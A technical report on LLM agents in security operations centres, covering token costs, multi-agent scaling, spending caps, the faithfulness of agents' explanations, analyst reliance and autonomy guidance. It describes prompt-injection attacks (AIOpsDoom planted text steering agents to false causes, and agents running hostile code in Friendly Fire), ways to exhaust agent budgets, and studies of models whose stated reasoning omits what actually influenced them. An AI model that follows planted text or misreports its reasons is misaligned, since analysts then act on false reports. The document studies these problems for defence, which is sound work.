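With caching, the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. Caching suits agents well because each call repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour.

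Summaries shorten the history. AIDA's planning agent, for instance, receives the newest search result in full and earlier evidence as summaries. The table shows how these changes and cheaper models would affect the example.

| Change | One agent | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.36 | $11.36 |
| Summaries a fifth as long as the older entries | $0.81 | $5.34 |
| Caching for five minutes | $0.37 | $2.64 |
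| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.68 | $5.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with caching | $0.21 | $1.56 |
| A model at $0.20 and $0.50 per million tokens | $0.06 | $0.54 |

The row for summaries leaves out the cost of writing them. The Sonnet 5 rows use Anthropic's standard price. The company had planned to raise it to $3 and $15 in September 2026 but left it unchanged. The last row uses the price of Grok 4 Fast, a cheap model from xAI.

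Caching is the safest way to save money because the model still receives all the evidence. Summaries can leave out a detail that matters later, and planted text can distort them. For a single agent that already uses caching, summaries would also save only about one cent. A pause of more than five minutes, for example while an analyst decides on a request, can cancel much of caching's saving because the history has to be stored again, which costs money.

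Smaller models can save the most, but their quality varies widely. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five open models on 300 alerts and scored each model by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses attacks or raises false alarms. Qwen3.5 9B, a model with nine billion parameters, scored 0.952, the same as GPT-4.1. The larger Llama 3.1 70B and gpt-oss-120B scored 0.656 and 0.717, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.098. Size is therefore a poor guide to quality, and a SOC should test a cheaper model on its own alerts and repeat the prompt injection tests on it.

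According to Help Net Security, Mandiant recommends smaller models for routine work such as parsing alerts and more powerful ones for complex investigations. An attacker could exploit this by making a serious intrusion look routine, so a smaller model's verdict on a high-severity alert should not be final.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can raise the cost sharply. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) estimates that this multiplies the number of tokens they write by 10 to 100. A tenfold increase would raise the cost of the single agent from $1.36 to $3.16, even if the software kept the reasoning out of the history.

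### Measured costs in security work

Real alert triage can cost much less than the worked example. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues using GPT-4.1, five common ways of organising a single agent's work cost between $0.016 and $0.107 per alert, and AIDA cost $0.109. At 10,000 alerts a day, the daily cost would be between $160 and $1,090. These investigations needed only a few searches, whereas the worked example is a longer case with 20 calls.

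Higher spending did not reliably improve the verdicts. The table compares three of the five methods with AIDA on the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks.

| Method | Tokens per alert | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| One pass with at most three searches | 5,075 | 40.4% |
| Three separate investigations and a majority vote | 28,002 | 54.2% |
| One investigation, after which the agent checks its own verdict | 33,438 | 70.2% |
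| AIDA | 33,942 | 3.1% |

The last two methods, self-checking and AIDA, used almost the same number of tokens, but self-checking had the worst results and AIDA had the best. When the agent checked its own verdicts, it corrected 25 mistakes but changed 132 correct verdicts to wrong ones. In AIDA, one agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA also requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it.

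AIDA's low miss rate may not carry over to other attacks, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning. In a second recording with more varied attacks, AIDA missed one of about 20 attack alerts. None of the tests included text planted to mislead the agents.

Analysts' time can cost far more than tokens. Google estimates that a person needs 30 minutes to review an alert. At an assumed $50 an hour, each escalated alert costs $25, or about as much as 230 AIDA investigations. An agent that saves a few cents but sends many more harmless alerts to analysts is therefore poor value, as is one that saves money by closing alerts about real attacks.

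*TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects early warnings of threats from social media. The system cost about $37 a day over 31 days, of which $15.60 went to model calls, $14 to computing and $8 to access to posts. Investigations accounted for only about 6% of the model bill, so an estimate based on them alone would have missed most of the spending.

### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. It tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget. The table shows the lowest and highest change in average success rate compared with a single agent.

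| Task | Change with a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a game | −70% to −39% |

The average change over all tasks and teams was −0.3%. Financial analysis benefited because separate agents could examine company filings, news and operations at the same time. In the planning game, each step depended on the one before, so the teams spent much of their budget on messages about work that one agent could do directly.

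The work rarely divided as neatly as in the four-call example above. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, while teams whose members communicated needed between 26.1 and 44.3. Kim and colleagues estimate that, with a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left for its own reasoning.

They also suggest that extra agents help little once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is a rule of thumb, because the evidence for it weakened when the researchers allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark. Their model also explained only about 37% of the variation in performance on combinations it had not been fitted to.

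*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also cites several studies in which gains level off or reverse as teams grow. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, performance rose and then fell as the number of agents grew, and on logic questions it sometimes fell from the start.

None of these benchmarks measures alert triage, but a SOC can apply the same distinction. Tracing the intruder on the web server is mostly sequential, because each search depends on the results of the last one. Checking 50 other machines for the same malicious file is easy to split among agents, which hardly need to communicate.

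The closest evidence from a SOC task is a test in which Tsegai and colleagues removed parts of AIDA. On 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks, the investigating agent alone used 6,737 tokens per alert and scored 0.917. The full team of agents used 36,988 tokens per alert and scored 0.952, a difference that could be due to chance. Both missed four attacks. The single agent escalated five harmless alerts, and the full team escalated one.

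The extra agents could still be worth the money. At AIDA's average price per token, they would add about $29 to the cost of handling the 300 alerts. Four fewer false escalations would save $100 of analysts' time at the rate assumed above. A SOC would need a larger test to find out whether that saving is real.

### How an attacker can use up the budget

Outsiders can make an agent spend money and time by triggering alerts. No public report appears to document an attacker deliberately exhausting a SOC agent's budget, but the formulas show two ways to do it.

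An attacker can raise costs and cause delay by triggering many investigations. If each investigation costs $1.36, 10,000 false alerts cost $13,600. At 12.7 seconds each, they take about 35 hours to investigate, or three and a half hours if ten investigations can run at once, and the alert for the real attack may be near the end of the queue. Harmless alerts can also take more work than obvious attacks. AIDA made 4.8 searches on average before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, because it needs more evidence to close an alert.

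The second way is to make each investigation longer. An intruder can leave a trail of files, addresses and accounts that each require another search, or fill log fields with long text. In the example, doubling the number of calls from 20 to 40 raises the cost from $1.36 to $4.32. With 20 calls, tripling the text that each call adds raises the cost to $2.88. In a team of agents, planted text that makes them exchange useless messages increases both the number of calls and the amount of text the agents read.

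An agent stuck in a loop can quickly run up a large bill even without an attacker. In an accident described by Mandiant, an accounting agent made more than 15,000 calls to outside services in less than an hour, according to Help Net Security. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted the company's transactions. The average of about $3.30 per call is almost 50 times the cost of a model call in the worked example, so the case can't be used to estimate what a SOC agent would cost.

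*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, also lists runaway bills and charges from endless loops among accidents with AI agents. Its chart counts 10 of 137 damaging incidents as financial harm, but the text gives 19, so the figures show that such accidents happen but not reliably how often.

### Fixed rules first

Fixed rules can reduce costs by handling alerts with a known cause and combining repeated ones before they reach the agent, so that 500 failed logins from one address lead to a single investigation. Suppose the company with the web server receives 1,000 alerts a day. Sending them all to the agent at $1.36 each would cost $1,360. If rules handled or combined 800 of them, and the agent used caching for the rest, the daily cost would fall to about $75.

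The rules must not combine alerts too freely, because an intruder could then hide a real attack in a group of decoys. A safe rule would combine only alerts with the same source, target and type, and start a new investigation if any of these changed.

### Spending caps and the safe state

A spending cap can stop the agent before it finishes with an alert, so the system needs a safe state in which to leave that alert. For triage, as after a refusal, the safe state is an open alert in an analyst's queue, with the evidence found so far.

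AIDA limits its planning agent to five searches per round and three rounds per alert. The deciding agent must then close or escalate the alert, even if evidence is still missing. This suits a benchmark in which every alert needs a verdict, but it is risky in a SOC. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, one common type of agent escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when all its searches found records, but only 11.9% after two searches found nothing. An agent forced to decide after several empty searches could therefore close an alert about a real attack.

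A single cap for the whole SOC is also dangerous, because an attacker who exhausts it stops every investigation. Several smaller caps limit the damage. The amounts in the table are examples.

| Cap | Example | What happens when the agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Text from one search | 1,000 tokens | The software returns the first records and the total number of matches, and marks the result as incomplete. |
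| One investigation | 20 calls or five minutes | The alert stays open, and an analyst receives the evidence so far. |
| Alerts from one source | $10 an hour | Further alerts from that source go to an analyst as a group, while other investigations continue. |
| All ordinary alerts | $200 a day | They wait for an analyst, while high-severity alerts use a separate reserve. |
| High-severity reserve | $100 a day | The SOC calls in more staff, and fixed rules continue to contain known threats. |

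An attacker can get around the cap on each source by using many addresses, so the SOC also needs caps on each type of alert or each targeted machine. The cap on search results can cut off evidence, so the agent needs a notice when a result is incomplete.

Ordinary software outside the model should count calls and spending, because planted text could cause a model to ignore a limit in its instructions. The software should block any call that would exceed the limit, since a bill or daily report would arrive too late to stop a loop like the accounting agent's.

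A sudden change in spending can also be a sign of an attack. Mandiant advises security teams to raise an alert when the ratio of tokens read to tokens written jumps, because this may indicate prompt injection or an attempt to overload the system. That alert should go directly to a person, because sending it to the same agent would start another investigation and use more of the budget.

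## Judging an agent's explanations

When an LLM agent hands a case to an analyst, its report usually includes reasons. Readable reasons are one of the main arguments for using an LLM as a defender. A trained policy turns a list of numbers into a probability for each action, so an analyst who wants to know why it restored a machine can only examine more numbers. An LLM agent can state a reason in a sentence, which is partly why Castro and colleagues studied LLM defenders. But a well-written explanation may misdescribe the incident or omit what led the agent to act.

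### Three questions about a reason

Suppose an agent isolates the company's web server and writes that the server started a shell and then contacted an unknown address. An analyst can ask three separate questions about this reason:

- Is it understandable? The analyst can tell what the agent claims and how the claim supports isolating the server.
- Is it true of the incident? The records show both the shell and the connection.
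- Is it faithful? The shell and the connection are what determined the agent's choice.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes a common definition by Jacovi and Goldberg, in which a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader, whether or not it is true or faithful. The table shows how an explanation can be true or faithful without being both.

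| | True of the incident | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The shell and the connection occurred, and they led the agent to isolate the server. | The agent misread which machine made the connection and acted on that misreading. |
| Unfaithful | The shell and the connection occurred, but a planted sentence led the agent to isolate the server. | A planted sentence led the agent to isolate the server, and the agent invented the connection. |

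During an incident, the analyst mainly needs to know whether the agent's stated reason is true. Faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation reflects why the agent acted, matters to anyone who wants to predict what the agent will do next time or find out whether an attacker steered it.

### The 499 reasons in CAGE Challenge 4

Castro and colleagues examined one 500-step episode in which o3-mini defended the headquarters and trained policies defended the other zones. At every step, o3-mini returned an action and a reason for it. Excluding the initial step left 499 reasons.

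The researchers used an embedding model to turn each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. They reduced each list to three numbers and applied k-means clustering, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups by their distance from each group's centre. They settled on four groups using two standard measures of how well the groups fit the data. GPT-4o then summarised each group in a sentence, and the researchers wrote their own descriptions.

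| Reasons | Situation the model described | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | It saw no suspicious activity and was free to act. | It placed decoys and analysed machines as a precaution. |
| 103 | It saw repeated low-level connection warnings, or other defenders reported malicious activity. | It analysed machines, or removed processes as a precaution. |
| 93 | An earlier decoy or analysis had failed. | It ran an analysis to find the cause. |
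| 101 | A decoy was still in progress. | It ran an analysis to check the decoy and look for early signs of the attacker. |

Castro and colleagues see a structured defensive strategy in these groups. The wording fits that description, but 194 of the reasons (39%) were about the model's own failed or unfinished actions rather than the attacker. The researchers suggest that describing each action more clearly in the prompt might reduce this confusion.

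The researchers also found reasons that misread other defenders' messages or changed the meaning of an action, but did not count them. Clustering is unlikely to reveal such mistakes. For example, a reason that names defender 4 instead of defender 3 differs from the correct one by a single digit, so the two would probably end up in the same group. Someone has to compare the reason with the message to find the error.

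Clustering also cannot establish faithfulness, because it compares the reasons with each other and not with what caused the actions. If the model had chosen its actions on some other basis and then written reasons to fit, the groups could look the same. A test of faithfulness has to change the information a reason cites and check whether the action changes. For example, the researchers could take a step at which the model said it removed a process because another defender had reported a compromise, replace that report with "no compromise", and run both versions many times. If the model removed the process just as often without the reported compromise, the report probably did not determine the choice. The runs have to be repeated because the model ran with a setting that makes its answers vary.

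### Explaining a trained policy

Researchers explain trained policies by measuring what changes their output or score. Feature attribution divides the credit for a result among the policy's inputs. A common version, SHAP, averages the effect of adding each input across all possible orders of adding them.

Suppose a policy restores a machine with 10% probability when given no information, 50% when given only the fact that the attacker has access, 20% when given only the fact that the attacker has scanned the machine, and 80% when given both. Access raises the probability by 40 percentage points if it is added first and 60 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 50. The scan raises it by 10 or 30, so its share is 20. The two shares add up to the full rise from 10% to 80%.

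*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied SHAP to several trained defenders in a simulated network. Whichever attacker a defender had trained against, the most important input was information about the attacker's access, followed by information about the attacker's scans. When the researchers removed inputs one at a time, the defenders' rewards changed most without the access information, which was also the top input under SHAP.

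Reward decomposition instead shows which consequences a policy expects. Its designers train it to estimate each part of the score separately. In a network like the one in CAGE Challenge 4, the estimates for a compromised mail server might look like this:

| Expected points | Restore the server | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Service lost by employees | −6 | −1 |
| Disruption by the attacker | −1 | −14 |
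| Charge for restoring | −1 | 0 |
| Total | −8 | −15 |

One explanation is that the policy restores the server because doing so should avoid 13 points of disruption while incurring six points for lost service and the penalty for restoring. This explanation is faithful if the policy picks the action with the best estimated total. KEEP, the trained policy that Castro and colleagues used, directly learns a probability for each action, so separate point estimates might not match how it chooses.

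Unlike an LLM's written explanation, both methods give evidence about what drives a policy's choices. But their output is harder to read, and it doesn't show whether a choice suits the incident. SHAP can also mislead when inputs normally change together, because it may test combinations that never occur on a real network.

An LLM can put a trained policy's choices into words, but it may also justify the wrong ones. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) asked LLMs to explain 20 demonstrably wrong actions by another software agent. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each fluently justified 16 of them, and a Gemini model justified 19. They presented the mistakes as, for example, caution about costs or obedience to a forecast. Twenty cases are too few to rank the three models, and the models are old. Still, even the lowest rate was 80%, so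 an LLM's account of another program's choice needs checking against the program itself.

### Evidence on whether models' reasoning is faithful

Researchers often test whether an LLM explains its reasoning faithfully by asking it a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. When the hint changes the model's choice, a faithful explanation would mention the hint.

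In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share of reasoning that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Earlier tests by other researchers found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rates depend on the scoring method, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

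An analyst who receives only an agent's final report may not learn what influenced it. Many models write out their thinking before answering, and a keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the thinking but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though answers may also omit it because they are shorter. The 499 reasons from o3-mini were part of the model's answers.

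Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If SOC agents behave similarly, they may be least likely to mention planted text that looks like useful advice, such as an attack disguised as a repair.

Reading the full reasoning does not solve the problem either. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a model's reasoning changed the outcome. They stopped the model after each step, let it finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps in which the model checked for mistakes looked equally important, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%. LLM judges that read the reasoning were better than a simple baseline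 at finding the important steps, but fell well short of what was possible.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated decisions with their actions. When software extracted the decisions from free text, the two seemed to differ in 26.4% of cases for one model and 22.0% for another. When the agents put their decisions in a marked field, the mismatch fell to 0.7% and 1.8%, so most of the apparent inconsistency came from the extraction. A SOC can require such a field and have software compare it with the action, but a match does not show that the stated reasons led to the decision.

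Young mentions the argument that reasoning can be useful without being fully faithful, because it may reveal dangerous behaviour even if it does not exactly mirror the model's computation. Du and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, and their own results showed more influential steps on harder mathematics. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of reasoning to task difficulty. An agent's reasoning in a long investigation might therefore be more faithful than the reason it attaches to an easy alert. However, the tests by Young and by Du and colleagues used exam questions and mathematics, so their percentages do not apply directly to SOC agents.

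### Reasons from a manipulated agent

Manipulation can make an explanation more convincing. In the AIOpsDoom trials, the attacker caused errors and planted text that attributed them to a web server. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often added details of their own. In one case, the agent looked up the server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied, and included it in the report. The version was correct, but it had not caused the errors.

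An analyst who checks the version will find it accurate and may trust the rest of the report. Pasquini and colleagues expect such details to help a harmful repair get past human reviewers, but they did not test this on any reviewers. The report could be faithful in a narrow sense, since the agent may have adopted the false cause as its reason, but it would still leave out that the cause came from text an outsider wrote.

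An agent can also invent evidence, as the one Nakajima tested did when it wrongly flagged a genuine updater task as malicious. An analyst can expose invented evidence by comparing it with the records. An explanation that attaches true details to a false cause is harder to catch, because the analyst also has to check whether the details support the conclusion.

### Trust and justified reliance

Trust is an analyst's attitude toward an agent, while reliance is what the analyst does with its reports. Reliance is justified when the analyst accepts correct reports and rejects wrong ones. An analyst can trust an agent and still check its reports, or distrust it and accept them anyway because the queue is long.

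Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, such as a recommendation to isolate an uncompromised server, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag, such as an intrusion the agent left out of its summary. The opposite problem is disuse, in which people ignore good advice, often after too many false alarms.

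People leave an AI system's mistakes uncorrected partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research that found explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than solving the task alone. A link to the relevant log entry is therefore likely to help more than another paragraph of reasons. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice also reduces over-reliance, but doing this for every alert in a SOC would cancel much of the time the agent saves.

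Training or experience may matter too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The analysis controlled for age, sex, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds, but people who become cadets may differ in other ways, so military training may not have caused the gap.

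### Studies of security analysts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested how the style of an explanation affects alert triage. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Each alert came with an AI recommendation and one of four kinds of explanation: a confidence bar, two or three sentences of prose, a statement of what would have changed the recommendation, or a confidence bar with optional prose.

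| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time per alert | Participants changed their first judgement | Trust score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 12% | 54.2 |
| Prose | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 18% | 62.7 |
| What would change the result | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 19% | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar and optional prose | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 23% | 77.9 |

Prose alone was fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. This fits poorly with Rajhans's recommendation of prose as the main explanation for junior analysts. Showing what would have changed the agent's recommendation improved accuracy over prose but took more time and effort.

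Each style accounts for only 96 decisions, and Rajhans, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, advises caution about the small sample. The trust score comes from a questionnaire, so it does not show whether the trust was justified. The study also does not report how often participants followed wrong recommendations, which is the figure a SOC most needs.

Microsoft has also run trials of two of its own products. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested its agent for reported phishing emails. Analysts who used the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not tend to accept the agent's malicious verdicts without checking them. This is encouraging, but it covers only malicious verdicts, and an attacker who hides a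 detection makes the agent return a verdict of harmless. Part of the efficiency gain also came from the order in which the agent presented the emails, so explanations do not account for all of it.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes an earlier Microsoft trial with 149 novices. Those who used Microsoft's Security Copilot assistant worked 25.9% faster and were 7% more accurate than those who didn't. Microsoft was again testing its own product, participants knew whether they had the assistant, and nobody has independently repeated the trial.

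Evidence on model-written reports is less favourable. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts and a model produced together took less effort and were easier to read.

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations who had used LLMs. As the staff delegated more to these models, their concern shifted from false alarms to attacks they might miss by relying on the models too much. The interviews did not measure how often this happens, and there appears to be no published measurement of how often SOC analysts accept a wrong report from an agent that an attacker has manipulated.

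### Checking a report against the records

Nie and colleagues point out that an agent's success at a task does not show whether it used the evidence faithfully. A SOC can make the evidence easier to check by requiring the agent's report to cite a raw record for every factual claim. Ordinary software can then confirm that the record exists, comes from the right machine and time, and contains the claimed value. This would catch an invented connection or a changed address before an analyst reads the report.

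A citation alone does not show that an agent's explanation is true, because the records can also contain planted text. An agent manipulated by AIOpsDoom could cite a real error message as evidence for a false cause. The software should therefore mark every citation to a field that outsiders can fill, and the analyst should check the claims that decide the case against a source the attacker cannot write to. The table gives examples.

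| Claim in the report | Record that the agent cites | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator approved the activity. | A comment in a command line | The company's list of approved changes, or a call to the administrator |
| An outdated web server caused the errors. | An error message containing a visitor's text | A count of failed requests by source address, and a test of whether ordinary pages still load |
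| An updater task is malicious. | The task's entry on a compromised machine | The program's digital signature, checked elsewhere, and the same task on a clean machine |
| A payroll workstation caused the failed logons. | The username and domain fields | The source address in the firewall's own record |

Whether a route is safe depends on what access the attacker has. An outsider normally cannot change the firewall's record of a connection, but an intruder with full control of a server can falsify what that server reports about itself. A second LLM is not an independent check if it reads the same planted text.

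*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) notes that many methods for improving agents' reasoning never check whether the evidence available at the time supported each step. The software should therefore record which search results the agent had received before it reached each conclusion. Otherwise, an agent could reach a conclusion first and find a record to support it afterwards.

Citations also cannot show evidence the agent never retrieved. Tsegai and colleagues found that missed attacks were strongly associated with incomplete searches. The report should therefore list every search, including those that returned nothing, and what the agent did not examine.

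For important cases, the SOC can also test what influenced the verdict by rerunning the investigation with text written by outsiders replaced by labels. It does this several times because the agent's answers vary. If the verdict changes, an analyst should read the removed text, which may be an attack on the agent or genuine evidence. If removing a record the agent cited doesn't change the verdict, that record may not have mattered, or other records may have supported the same conclusion.

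### Planting known errors

A SOC can measure how much its analysts rely on the agent by adding false reports to their work and counting how many they reject. The tester uses closed cases with known answers to prepare both correct and false reports in the agent's usual style. The false ones should include wrong addresses, invented justifications, true details attached to a false cause, and summaries that leave out an attack. Analysts should know that tests take place but not which reports are part of them. The test software has to intercept their decisions so that nobody isolates a real server because of a false report.

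The results should include two separate rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of false reports that analysts accept, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct reports that they reject. The table uses invented numbers for a test with 40 false reports and 160 correct ones, and compares accepting every report with two ways of reviewing them.

| | Accept everything | Ordinary review | Review with record checks |
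|---|---|---|---|
| False reports accepted | 40 of 40 (100%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Correct reports rejected | 0 of 160 (0%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | 24 of 160 (15%) |
| Right decisions overall | 80% | 87% | 86% |

The record checks cut false acceptances by more than half, but they also make analysts reject more correct reports, so the overall share of right decisions falls slightly. That share is a poor measure of the review on its own, because an analyst who accepts every report is right 80% of the time without detecting any errors.

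Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong. If it produces 2,000 reports a month and 5% are false, analysts using ordinary review would accept 25 of the 100 false reports and reject 190 of the 1,900 correct ones. With record checks, they would accept 10 and reject 285. The SOC would avoid 15 false acceptances but carry out 95 more unnecessary investigations. At 30 minutes each, these would take 47.5 hours, or a little over three hours for each false acceptance avoided, plus the time for the checks themselves. That is little work to avoid an error that leaves an intruder in the network, but a lot to avoid one that only mislabels a harmless scan.

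A test of this size gives only a rough estimate. With 10 acceptances among 40 false reports, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 40%, and the drop from 10 to four could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a drop from 25% to 10% would take about 100 false reports for each kind of review. The SOC can collect them over several months, which also makes the test more realistic, because analysts who find an error in every fifth report are likely to check more carefully than those who rarely see one.

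Whoever runs the test should also count each type of error separately. If three of the four false reports that still go undetected attach true details to a false cause, more citations are unlikely to help. Analysts would instead need practice checking whether the cited facts could have caused the incident.

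## Deciding what an agent may do without approval

A fast attack may leave an analyst very little time to check an LLM agent's report. An organisation therefore has to decide in advance which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it may never take. Security companies, researchers and governments disagree about how much to allow.

### The dispute over deployment

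The argument for giving agents more authority rests on speed. On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about agentic offensive frameworks, programs in which language models automate stages of an intrusion. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA had responded to many incidents involving these tools, which use known methods against known weaknesses but work faster and on more targets. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) points out that an intrusion that goes from first access to data theft in minutes leaves people no time to respond on their own.

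Some practitioners conclude that defenders must automate too. John Harmon of the security company Elastic, quoted by MeriTalk, cites his company's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. He wants agents to help with triage and response while people oversee critical decisions. David Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, writes in SC Media that defence must run as fast as the attack, on models that defenders control.

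The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also plans to build agents that find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Computer Weekly reports that these agents might not need a person to intervene.

Harmon and Mytton both work for companies that sell security software. Mytton's main example is the Hugging Face intrusion, which lasted for days. AI helped by detecting the intruder and reconstructing events, so the case is stronger evidence for fast analysis than for containment without approval. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. CISA's later alert is better evidence that fast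 attacks are happening, although it gave no number of incidents.

The AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure at all. It argues that no change to the model can fix prompt injection, citing the Friendly Fire experiment, in which coding agents ran a hostile program while reviewing a library. Its advice extends beyond agents that run code to any agent that reads untrusted data and whose output informs security-critical decisions, which would rule out even a triage agent with no power to act.

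One experiment is weak support for such a broad ban. Friendly Fire shows that an attacker can turn an agent with wide powers against its user, but the AI Now Institute did not compare that harm with the harm from attacks that a SOC would miss, or contain too late, without an agent. The case for the ban is strongest in critical infrastructure, where one wrong action can interrupt a service many people depend on.

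Others accept agents with narrow powers. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, proposes that organisations approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance. Each class would have a clear owner, checks by ordinary software and a tested way to undo the action. Changes with broad or uncertain effects would still need a person's approval.

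Florian Roth of Nextron Systems would rather have an organisation reduce the number of urgent decisions by removing every service, account and connection it cannot justify. He told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. Some of that hour may be spent finding someone with the authority to decide, and an organisation can shorten that search without giving an agent any new power. CISA recommends naming the people who may contain an attack. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the agency also urged authorisation in advance.

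### What national agencies recommend

The most detailed guidance dates from 1 May 2026. ASD's ACSC (2026), Australia's national cyber security centre, published it with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also recommend the following:

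- The people who design or operate the system decide which actions need approval. The agent does not.
- A person approves every high-impact action before the agent carries it out. Approval also covers actions where mistakes are expensive, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records.
- The system holds any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it.
- In uncertain situations, the agent stops and refers the matter to a person.
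- The organisation increases the agent's autonomy in phases and reduces it again after failures.

These recommendations are not legally binding. Read strictly, they rule out an agent that isolates servers on its own, and perhaps a triage agent too, since security logs often contain sensitive data. But ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes later advice in which five of the six agencies tell organisations to put cyber defence and incident response first when allocating AI capacity. The agencies evidently expect defenders to use AI for some of this work.

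ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest that several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and that a person also approve high-risk ones. This recommendation suits a SOC poorly because agents that read the same text planted by an attacker may all approve the same mistake.

On 20 August 2026, NCSC published interim advice on agentic AI, which formal guidance will replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the advice's three levels of oversight: people approve each action beforehand, monitor the agent and intervene when necessary, or do not review its actions. For higher-risk uses, NCSC recommends human oversight, named people responsible for the agent and limits enforced by software. Under earlier NCSC advice, no agent is ready for deployment if the organisation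 cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

In September, Dave Chismon, NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote about defensive agents in *One does not simply defend agentically*. It opens with a maxim by the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker mainly has to make a tool work, while a defender also has to show the rest of the business that the tool won't break anything.

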